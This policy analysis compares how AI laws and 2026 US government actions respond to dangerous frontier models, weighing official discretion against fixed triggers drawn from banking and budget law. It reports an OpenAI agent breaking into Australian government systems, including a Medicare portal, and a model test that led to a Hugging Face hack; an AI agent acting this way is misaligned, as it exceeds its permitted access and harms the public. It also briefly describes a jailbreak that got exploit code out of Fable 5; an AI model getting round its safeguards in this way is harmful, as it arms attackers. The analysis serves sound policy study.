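The EU AI Act's presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP is the most automatic provision in any of the enacted laws, since it takes effect without any official decision. But the threshold only determines which models the rules cover, so it places duties on the developer and none on the Commission.

Developers of these models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines for this for companies that sign it. A first report is due within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

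The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026. The Commission "may" demand documents and information (Article 91), and the AI Office "may" evaluate the model itself (Article 92). The Commission "may" also request that the developer comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). It can request that a developer reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern".

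The power is stronger than the word "request" suggests, because a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can choose whether to impose the fine, and it may also settle the matter by accepting binding commitments from the developer.

Suppose a developer reports on March 1 that agents running on its model have damaged a power grid. The Commission could demand records that week, evaluate the model in April and have it withdrawn in May. It could also do nothing without missing any deadline in these articles. The Commission has a deadline for deciding whether to act only if the scientific panel sends it a qualified alert.

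South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Article 32 sets safety duties for "high-performance AI", as the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* calls it, and a decree sets the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Developers must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life, keep a system for responding to accidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry may investigate a suspected violation and order the company to stop or correct it.

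A company that refuses an inspection or disobeys an order can be fined, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The news site AlgeriaTech gives the maximum as 30 million won (roughly $20,000) per violation. The ministry has announced a grace period of at least a year. AlgeriaTech reports that it covers only fines, but the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, the better authority on Korean practice, reports that it also covers investigations and corrective orders. If Shin & Kim is right, officials have largely chosen not to use their discretion during the law's first year.

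The United States also briefly had a federal reporting requirement. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to make companies report to the Commerce Department on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the results of safety tests. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to collect these reports every quarter. Neither the order nor the proposed rule required the government to respond to anything a company reported. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the department never finalized the rule.

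| Law | When officials hear of an incident | Strongest power over a model | Largest penalty | Degree of binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None | $1 million per violation | Report only, with a duty to review it |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | None on the strength of a report alone | $1 million, then $3 million | Report only |
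| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | None on the strength of a report alone | $1 million, then $3 million | Report only |
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Power to act, with a duty to decide after an expert alert |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Through the developer's safety submissions | Order to stop or correct a violation | 30 million won | Power to act |

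For frontier models, no law in the table imposes more than a duty to decide. The EU's seven-day duty to act after a serious incident comes closer to a tied response, but it covers only AI systems in high-risk uses.

### How California's shutdown provision disappeared

California's legislators had considered much heavier duties in SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) describes the bill as it stood that March. Before training a covered model, a developer had to determine whether it could reasonably rule out, with a margin for safety, a "hazardous capability", such as enabling a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. A developer that could not rule this out had to build in the means to shut the model down completely, and was not allowed to begin training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm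 remained.

The bill also required a developer that had cleared a model by honest mistake to report the error within 30 days of finishing training and to stop operating the model until it complied with the rest of the law. This tied a firm consequence to a finding in advance, but the developer had to carry it out.

Officials had much more freedom. A new Frontier Model Division would review developers' yearly certifications and advise the Attorney General on possible violations. The Attorney General could then ask a court to order a full shutdown or the deletion of the model's weights, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Even in its strongest form, SB 1047 did not require the government to act when a model crossed a threshold. Its failure is therefore evidence about how much legislators could impose on developers, but weaker evidence about whether they would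 have accepted a duty on officials, because no one proposed one to them.

The bill passed the state Senate by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that on August 15 Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division and the penalty for perjury "in response to industry advice". The Assembly passed the weaker bill by 48 to 16, and the Senate approved the changes by 30 to 9. The bill still included a smaller oversight board, the shutdown requirement and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

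Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do and how fast they were changing, but agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe and that consequences for bad actors had to be "clear and enforceable".

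Taken at face value, the message is an argument for thresholds based on capabilities, with real consequences. The law Newsom signed a year later kept the compute threshold and dropped most of the consequences. The message may not fully explain the decision, since industry insiders had lobbied the governor's office heavily, according to the public broadcaster KQED.

Legislators also narrowed SB 53 before enacting it. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out amendments that would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down their models, but not to have that ability. The enacted law doesn't mention shutdown.

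The enacted law leaves out a kind of critical safety incident that the July amendments had added, a less noticed change that matters more for tied responses. This fifth kind of incident was a model reaching one of its developer's dangerous-capability thresholds for the first time. The developer would have had to report it to the Attorney General, who then had the role that Cal OES has now. OpenAI, for example, would have had to tell the state when it first treated a model as High in hacking, if its framework listed that level as a dangerous-capability threshold. This was the report to which a later legislature could most easily have attached a response.

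Legislators also narrowed the definitions of the remaining incidents. Under the July text, a loss of control counted if it damaged property, and deception of the developer counted without proof that it materially increased catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face hack would have had a better chance of qualifying under either of these earlier definitions.

### Whether the tests were too immature

Legislatures have good reason not to restrict a product because of a test that experts distrust, and this concern appears in California's legislative record. SB 53 once required yearly independent audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection delayed the audits until 2030 to give the auditing market time to develop, citing public comments that outside evaluation of AI was immature and lacked standards, and that evaluators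 often lacked access to the models. Anthropic later could not determine whether its models had crossed a biology threshold, which suggests that the doubts about testing were sound.

The immaturity of auditing was a reason to delay the audit requirement, though, and it was already delayed by more than four years. Legislators deleted the requirement less than two months later. Auditing can hardly have become less mature over the summer, so immaturity doesn't seem to explain the deletion. The same committee's September analysis lists it among changes made "to address opposition concerns".

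Immature tests also don't explain why Cal OES has no deadline. An official doesn't need a capability evaluation to decide within 30 days whether to investigate a report that a model has killed someone.

Immature testing is a well-supported explanation for why no state tied a restriction to a capability score. Illinois required audits while the field was still young, but this is consistent with the explanation because the audits do not depend on a valid score. An auditor can check that a company ran the tests and applied the protections it had promised, even if the tests are poor measures of danger. Illinois also gave auditors until 2028 to prepare. However, immature testing does not explain why the states left out duties to review and decide.

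### Lighter bills and the companies that preferred them

The stricter bills fared worse. In California, SB 1047 was vetoed, while SB 53, which the Assembly committee called "very light-touch", became law. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. MultiState recounts that Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's, and that the compromise used much of the Californian text. The compromise dropped the ban on deployment.

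It is less clear when New York's audit requirement was dropped. MultiState notes that earlier drafts required audits and the final act does not. The Californian committee's July 2025 analysis says the bill that both houses in New York passed included audits, but it cites an earlier version of the text. Legislators may therefore have dropped the requirement before the governor became involved, so its removal is weaker evidence of the governor's influence than the rewriting of the rest of the bill.

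The three state laws were also not independent decisions, since New York borrowed from California and Illinois built on both. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers meant the series to create a national standard and estimated that the three states hold about 40% of the American AI market. If California left something out for its own reasons, the other two states could easily have copied the omission without considering it.

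Illinois shows that a later law can require more than the laws it copies. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported SB 315, according to Particle News, while trade groups warned about liability, unclear standards and the effect on open-source work. The companies' support helps explain why Illinois could add an audit. Auditing a company against its own framework lets the company set the standard, and it puts pressure on competitors whose frameworks are less thorough or less faithfully followed.

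Direct evidence shows that companies preferred flexible duties. In its letter supporting SB 53, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces, Anthropic favoured disclosure over the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. They also wanted a more flexible deadline for incident reports, because a company might not know all the facts within 15 days.

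The changes mostly favored industry. By September 2025, legislators had deleted the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited several kinds of incident to cases of actual harm. The committee explained that it was answering opponents. Together, the changes and this explanation are strong evidence that industry pressure led legislators to remove duties from developers.

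The evidence on duties for officials is indirect. The published letters don't argue against a fixed government response, but the bill did not propose one. An industry that resisted a $10 million penalty would probably have resisted an automatic suspension much harder, and legislators may have left one out because they expected that resistance. This inference is reasonable, but the drafting record doesn't confirm it. Companies also disagree with one another and change their minds. Within a year of its letter, Anthropic was asking Congress to let the government block dangerous releases.

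### Staff and expertise

Cal OES coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires, and SB 53 gives it no AI evaluators, so it would have struggled to meet a duty to judge a model within 30 days. In July 2025, the Assembly committee asked whether the Attorney General, then the recipient of the reports, was the right authority to respond quickly to an imminent threat. It concluded that law enforcement was better equipped, which is why the most urgent reports go to law enforcement first.

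But the legislature was partly responsible for California's lack of an expert agency. The Frontier Model Division would have issued safety standards, accredited outside certifiers and reviewed developers' reports, and Wiener removed it on industry advice. If legislators had wanted officials to act on reports and worried only about expertise, they could have kept the division and postponed the duty to act until it had hired staff.

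Other governments have created specialist bodies. New York is setting up an office that large developers will pay for. The EU has the AI Office, a scientific panel and the power to evaluate models directly. South Korea's act provides for an AI Safety Research Institute. Yet each of the three laws either leaves the decision to restrict a model to officials' judgement or gives them no power to restrict one. A shortage of staff can explain why a particular duty would be unrealistic in California, but it is still a guess as a general explanation.

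### What the US Constitution allows

The Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from giving it to someone else. A lawyer might therefore object that a legislature cannot let an official or a test score determine when a legal restriction begins. The Supreme Court settled the basic question for tied responses in a dispute about sugar and hides.

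The Tariff Act of 1890 let sugar, molasses, coffee, tea and hides into the country free of duty. If the President found that a country exporting them charged "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable" duties on American goods, the act required him to suspend free entry for that country's products. The rates Congress had already set in the act then applied. Importers argued that this gave the President the power to make law.

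In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Court disagreed. It reasoned that Congress had decided what would happen and the President only had to determine whether the named event had occurred, which made him the "mere agent of the law-making department". On the scale of six degrees, the provision counts as requiring officials to take a named action, but its trigger was a standard because the President had to judge which duties were unreasonable.

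*J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928) allowed more room for judgement. A 1922 act told the President to adjust a tariff by up to half when an investigation showed that it did not equalise the costs of production at home and abroad. President Coolidge had raised the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six, the most the act permitted. The Court upheld the increase because Congress had given the President an "intelligible principle" to follow. In 2025 it applied the same test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* and upheld the fees that pay for a federal telephone and internet subsidy.

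An AI law could require the Secretary of Commerce to suspend the release of any model that scores above 60% on a named test, once CAISI, the government's testing body, confirms the score. The Secretary would have less room for judgement than either President had. A broad power to restrict any model that seems dangerous would leave more of the lawmaking to the Secretary, so the fixed response is easier to defend under the nondelegation doctrine, if the doctrine matters here at all.

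State constitutions have their own versions of the doctrine, and California's courts have also accepted automatic links. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the California Supreme Court considered a proposed Alhambra ordinance that tied firefighters' minimum pay to pay in Los Angeles. Other governments would in effect have set the minimum, but the court found no unlawful delegation because Alhambra's voters would have made the basic choice.

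Congress has to be careful about who decides whether a threshold has been crossed. A 1985 budget law required automatic spending cuts when the projected deficit was too far above a target. The Comptroller General, who heads an office that audits the government for Congress, calculated the cuts, and the President had to order them. Congress could remove the Comptroller General by joint resolution.

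In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down this arrangement by seven votes to two. It held that Congress may not give the executive work of carrying out a law to an officer whom Congress can dismiss. A lower court had rejected the argument that the automatic cuts were an unlawful delegation, and the Supreme Court did not reach that question. An AI law could be struck down on the same ground as the cuts if the Comptroller General certified test results and the Secretary had to act on the certification. The law would avoid this problem if CAISI certified the results, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department.

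Relying on private laboratories raises a similar difficulty. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Court objected to a law that let some coal producers set binding terms for others. In *Consumers' Research*, it accepted a private company's role in calculating the subsidy fees because the company worked under a federal agency that kept the final decision. An outside laboratory could test a model, but the law would be safer from legal challenge if a government agency reviewed and adopted the result before a restriction began.

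A developer restricted without a prior hearing could also claim a denial of due process. Mine operators raised this objection to a 1977 law on strip mining. Under that law, federal inspectors who find an imminent danger to public health or safety "shall immediately order" the dangerous work to stop, and the hearing comes afterwards. The Supreme Court upheld these mandatory orders in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), citing the need for quick action, the criteria that limited inspectors' judgement and the operators' access to prompt review.

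These cases don't remove every legal risk. A developer might argue that a restriction on publishing model weights limits free speech, or that a state is regulating commerce beyond its borders. The second concern may have affected New York's law. MultiState notes that the final act covers only frontier models developed or operated in the state, which may help it withstand legal challenges. That change narrowed where the law applies but didn't affect what officials must do with a report.

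In his veto message, Newsom rejects the claim that California has no role in regulating AI's national security risks, which is the closest thing to a constitutional objection that he mentions. The US Constitution also cannot explain why the EU and South Korea chose "may". Private legal advice may have discouraged drafters from including a fixed response, but neither the veto message nor the Assembly committee's account of the September amendments gives constitutional law as a reason for leaving one out. Congress had been using such responses in tariff law for more than a century.

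## What the US government did in 2026 without a fixed response

No statute set out how US officials should respond to a dangerous model, so in 2026 they decided case by case. They asked for early access to new models, forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and persuaded OpenAI to limit a launch. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system, in which companies need the government's approval in practice to release a model, although no law requires it. For each step, it matters which fact prompted it, whether anyone was required to report that fact, how quickly officials moved, what legal power they used, and whether the developer could have predicted the step.

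### From Mythos to a voluntary framework

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete AISI's simulated network attack. The company thought no existing safeguards were sufficient, so it held the model back from general release and let only a handful of organisations use it (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Anthropic made that decision itself, and no federal law required the government to respond.

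The announcement still prompted the government to work on policy. Some administration officials publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft executive order in May would have given the government up to 90 days to review a new model, while some in the industry wanted 14. The White House scrapped the draft amid internal conflict, and on June 2 President Trump signed a smaller version, Executive Order 14409, with a limit of 30 days. The Next Web describes the 90-day review as mandatory, but Tech Policy Press notes that both texts ruled out compulsory licensing.

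The order does provide for a scope threshold, but developers can't see it. The text on the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* page requires agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability and has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* points out that developers will probably have to ask the government whether a model meets the threshold.

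Crossing the threshold does not oblige anyone to act. A developer may offer the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The order sets no deadline for officials to respond, and a developer can do little to challenge a designation, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The order therefore requires even less than California's SB 53, which makes the developer's report compulsory. The President could not have gone much further alone, because a compulsory permit would have needed a statutory basis, and Just Security notes that the order invokes no statute.

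### The export order of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect at once, and the company cut off all users because it could not reliably check their nationality.

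Officials acted because researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. No law required anyone to report such a bypass or defined how serious one had to be before the government acted, so Amazon's report was not a disclosed value.

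The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that officials used export controls only after Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that had turned up a few minor, previously known flaws. It also says that the letter gave no details of the government's concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence.

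The bypass matters mainly if it gave users something they could not get elsewhere. When Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even Anthropic's older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models and the tasks, so its claim is much easier to check than Sacks's description of a weapon.

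Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. These letters require no public notice or comment. The department had sent them before to block sales of advanced chips to China, but according to Rozenshtein this was the first time it had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He thought the legal authority was at least plausible.

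Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* expresses more doubt about the order's legal basis. One of the two provisions Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered foreign nationals from everywhere. It is also unclear whether someone who sends a prompt and reads the answer has received an export, because the model's weights stay on the company's servers. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members doubted existing law covered it.

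The start-up Legion LegalTech sued the government on June 23. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, far sooner than courts usually settle such questions.

Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also blocked more harmless coding requests. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed. In public, Lutnick wrote that the government had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Other developers could not tell from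 either explanation how serious a bypass would have to be for Commerce to act again.

Anthropic could hardly have foreseen the order. Ten days earlier, the President had signed a document disclaiming any licensing requirement, and the company had tested Fable's safeguards with the government before launch. If Sacks is right about the refused request, Anthropic had some warning that officials were unhappy, but it had no reason to expect them to use export law, which nobody had applied to a model before.

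A rule written in advance would have had to define a serious bypass, and whether it suspended Fable 5 would have depended on that definition. A law suspending any model with a "universal" jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour, would have left Fable 5 online, because no one had found such a jailbreak for it. If the law instead suspended any model that someone could get to write exploit code, it would have applied to Fable 5 and, on Anthropic's evidence, to every other model the company tested.

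Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easy the technique is to find. The Amazon technique would be awkward to score because, by Anthropic's account, it added almost no capability, but it might rate highly for ease, since it consisted of little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The proposal covers only what developers should do. A legislature that used the scale would have to decide how to combine the four scores and what total would require the government to act.

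### A request to OpenAI and an unpublished framework

On June 26, two weeks after the export order, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. It had shown the models' capabilities to officials, who had asked it to start with a limited release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" for users. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Conner recounts the episode in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

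The government came closest to responding to a disclosed value when OpenAI told officials what its model could do and they reacted before release. But OpenAI had no legal duty to tell them, and its launch announcement cited the government's request without naming a test result that had caused concern. Officials didn't use any legal power either, so there was no order for a court to review.

Conner argues that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. The timing fits, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) also describes pressure from the administration. But a company that wants the government's goodwill might have accepted a 12-day delay anyway.

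The delay limited access for outside users, so it did not reduce the risk from OpenAI's own testing. The Hugging Face hack, which came to light eight days after the reported clearance, began in the company's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and another model.

The June order called for a framework by August 1. The administration reportedly finished it in early August and declined to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) cites reports that the framework covers state-of-the-art closed-source models that pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told the magazine that neither "state of the art" nor "national security risk" was clearly defined, and that only a handful of companies had attended. In October, Conner still could not establish which models the framework covered or whether developers could share them with foreign governments. In early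 November, officials were still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the hacking test itself secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to do well or badly on it. But that doesn't justify hiding the review procedure. Smaller developers can't prepare for a review they know nothing about, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat companies alike. For instance, OpenAI mentioned no government request to wait in its announcements about GPT-6 Astra, and the public record doesn't show whether officials examined the model and found its safeguards good enough or decided not to get involved.

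### Deadlines for hiring auditors

In the autumn, the administration moved to public promises. On September 29, Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a voluntary accord with safety commitments but no dates, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Fortune, 2026). The task force started work in mid-October and told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

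Under the deadlines announced on December 3, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

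The companies agreed to these dates and had four weeks' notice of the first, so this was the most predictable step of the year. It was also the least binding, because a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty and the published commitments don't require any official to act on what an auditor finds.

In none of these steps did officials act on a figure that a law required a developer to report:

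| Step | What prompted it | Time taken | Legal power over developers | Could developers foresee it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2 | Mythos's hacking ability, which Anthropic had announced | About two months from the announcement | None | Largely, since a draft existed in May |
| Export order, June 12 | Amazon's report of a bypass | Three days from release | Export controls | Hardly |
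| Limit on GPT-5.6, June 26 | Capabilities that OpenAI showed officials voluntarily | 12 days until the reported clearance | None, only a request | Perhaps, after June 12 |
| Unpublished framework, early August | A deadline in the June order | About 60 days | None | Only those that officials briefed |
| Auditor deadline, set December 3 | The September accord | 65 days from the accord | None | Yes |

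### Quick action that was hard to review

Discretion let officials respond to a danger that no statute had named. Commerce acted three days after release and lifted the restriction once it was satisfied. If it had needed a new law about jailbreaks, it would still have been waiting in December. Conner, though a critic, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done much the same. Christakis writes in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have reflected a real cybersecurity concern but may also have been misguided or disproportionate. To fix a response in 2025, lawmakers would have had to anticipate this kind of jailbreak, and a compute threshold like California's doesn't measure whether a model's safeguards work.

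Critics object mainly to how officials made the decision. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government's only tools are too blunt for a proportionate response. An order to repair the filter within a week, while the model stayed online, might have fixed the same bypass with much less disruption. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some technology companies that had bet on Trump's hands-off approach began to miss Biden-style regulation.

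Anthropic's history with the administration made the order harder to judge. The company was already in court over the Pentagon's attempt to label it a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking capabilities. This does not prove that officials were retaliating, but because they had published neither a threshold nor detailed reasons, they could not show that they would have treated a competitor the same way.

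Anthropic was asking Congress that same month to give the government such a power, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted it to include protection against political favouritism. Most of the complaints concern secrecy, the lack of stated reasons and the use of a law designed for other purposes. Congress could correct all of these and still leave the decision to officials, so the episode supports a written procedure more than an automatic response.

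Two restrictions by one administration show that officials can act within days, and that a developer can lose its best product without knowing what standard it failed to meet. But two cases are too few to show how often officials make the right decision when they have discretion. Nobody knows whether attackers would have used the Amazon technique if Fable 5 had stayed online, and no country applied a fixed rule to the same models for comparison. Cases in which officials acted are also more likely to be public, so outsiders may never have heard of warnings that officials received and chose not to act on.

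### The breach that took 84 days to report

A government can't respond to an event it doesn't know about, even if it fixed its response in advance. On June 18, six days after the export order, an OpenAI agent got into four Australian government systems. In one of them, a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, the agent reached public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI told the Australian government on September 10, twelve weeks later.

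Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reconstructs the delay from press reports and OpenAI's account. OpenAI found the breach in mid-August, about eight weeks after it happened, while reviewing its agents' past activity because of the Hugging Face hack. It then took almost four more weeks to notify Australia. The company said it had meant to finish investigating before fully briefing the Australian agencies, but conceded that it should have shared its initial findings earlier. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told Altman he was disappointed by the slow disclosure.

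A 72-hour reporting deadline, like the one New York will apply from January, would have brought the notice forward by more than three weeks, to about August 18, if it had covered the breach. The first eight weeks would have passed anyway, because a developer can't report a breach it hasn't noticed. To shorten that period, a law would have to make developers check their agents' actions as they happen or soon afterwards.

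California's law would have helped less, because the breach injured nobody and the law does not list foreign governments among those with whom Cal OES may share a report.

Australia then added its own delay. OpenAI had emailed a public inbox that staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, checked once a day. They read the email on September 11 and alerted the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security, on September 15. The agency first asked OpenAI for details on September 22, 12 days after the email arrived. A designated contact for such reports and a deadline for following them up could have prevented most of that delay, while leaving ministers free to decide what to do next.

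## How fixed triggers have worked in banking, nuclear safety and budgets

American officials in several fields have worked for decades under rules that fix their response in advance, but no such rule covered dangerous AI models in 2026. Bank regulators must act when a bank's capital falls below set percentages. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) steps up its oversight when a reactor's safety results cross set thresholds. Congress has passed two laws that cut public spending automatically when the budget misses a target. Officials have mostly carried out the banking and nuclear responses, although the banking responses often came too late to limit the damage. Congress repeatedly softened or cancelled the budget cuts.

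### Bank supervisors who waited

A bank's capital is the difference between what it owns and what it owes. A bank that has $100 million in loans and other assets and owes its depositors $95 million can lose $5 million and still repay them in full. Further losses fall largely on the federal deposit insurance fund.

During the bank failures of the 1980s, supervisors often saw trouble coming and had the power to act, but waited. *Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined 72 randomly chosen banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards at the start of 1988. It concluded that regulators should have used stronger measures in 37 cases. Regulators preferred to work informally with cooperative managers, and they feared that a formal order would drive away the investors a weak bank needed.

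Twenty-two of the banks repaired both their capital and the underlying problem, and regulators had taken the strongest available action in 15 of those cases. Twenty banks repaired neither, and regulators had held back in 14 of those cases. This doesn't prove that strong action worked, because regulators may have been tougher on banks they thought they could save, but it gives little support for holding back.

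Capital was usually the last thing to deteriorate, after weak management had led to careless lending, then bad loans, then poor earnings. At least a year before the sample date, regulators had identified serious earnings problems in 71% of the banks and serious problems with assets in 61%. GAO therefore proposed a "tripwire" system that would require action at each stage, beginning with poor internal controls. Regulators could waive an action if they justified and documented the decision. They still objected, partly because they doubted that anyone could quantify the quality of a bank's management.

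In December 1991, Congress required regulators to act when a bank's capital fell too low, a system called *prompt corrective action* (PCA). Capital was the easiest part of a bank's condition to measure. Under a companion provision covering management, earnings and assets, a regulator "may" demand a plan from a bank that fails the standards, but is not required to. Regulators made little use of that provision.

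### Five categories of capital

PCA sorts banks by several ratios. The leverage ratio compares capital with total assets, while the risk-based ratios give risky assets more weight than safe ones. Tier 1 capital is the most dependable kind, mainly shareholders' equity. A bank that misses any one minimum drops a category, even if its other ratios are strong. The percentages below come from GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), and the required actions from the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1831o*.

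| Category | Total risk-based capital | Tier 1 risk-based capital | Leverage ratio | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | The bank may not pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalized |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | The same |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% | The regulator monitors the bank closely; the bank files a recovery plan, generally within 45 days, and faces limits on growth and new branches |
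| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% | The regulator takes at least one listed action, such as forcing a share sale or dismissing managers; executives need approval for bonuses |
| Critically undercapitalized | Any | Any | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | The regulator appoints a receiver within 90 days or documents a better course |

In 2015, regulators raised the Tier 1 percentages and added a separate measure of common equity.

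The law allows an override for the weakest banks but makes it harder to use over time. Suppose a bank becomes critically undercapitalized on January 1. By April 1, its regulator must appoint a receiver to take over the bank, or explain in writing why another action would serve the insurance fund better. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the fund, has to agree. An alternative chosen on April 1 expires on June 30 unless the regulator justifies it again.

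If the bank is still critically undercapitalized on average from October to December, the regulator must appoint a receiver. The regulator can grant extra time only if the bank is solvent, is earning money or improving, and meets other conditions, and if the heads of both agencies certify that they don't expect it to fail. If a failure then causes a large loss to the fund, an inspector general must investigate how the regulator supervised the bank, and can use the signed certifications to see who granted the extra time.

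### What happened in the 2008 crisis

In 2007, before the crisis, GAO reported that regulators had generally applied PCA as the law required. But few banks were failing, so the system had not faced a serious test.

Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the three lowest categories, and 270 of them failed. Of the other 299, only 30 were open, adequately capitalized and off the official list of problem banks at the end of the period. Another 25 banks failed without entering any of the three categories.

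All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money, which PCA was meant to prevent. The median loss was 27.7% of a bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 banks that failed without going through PCA. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that PCA reduced losses by one to three percentage points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

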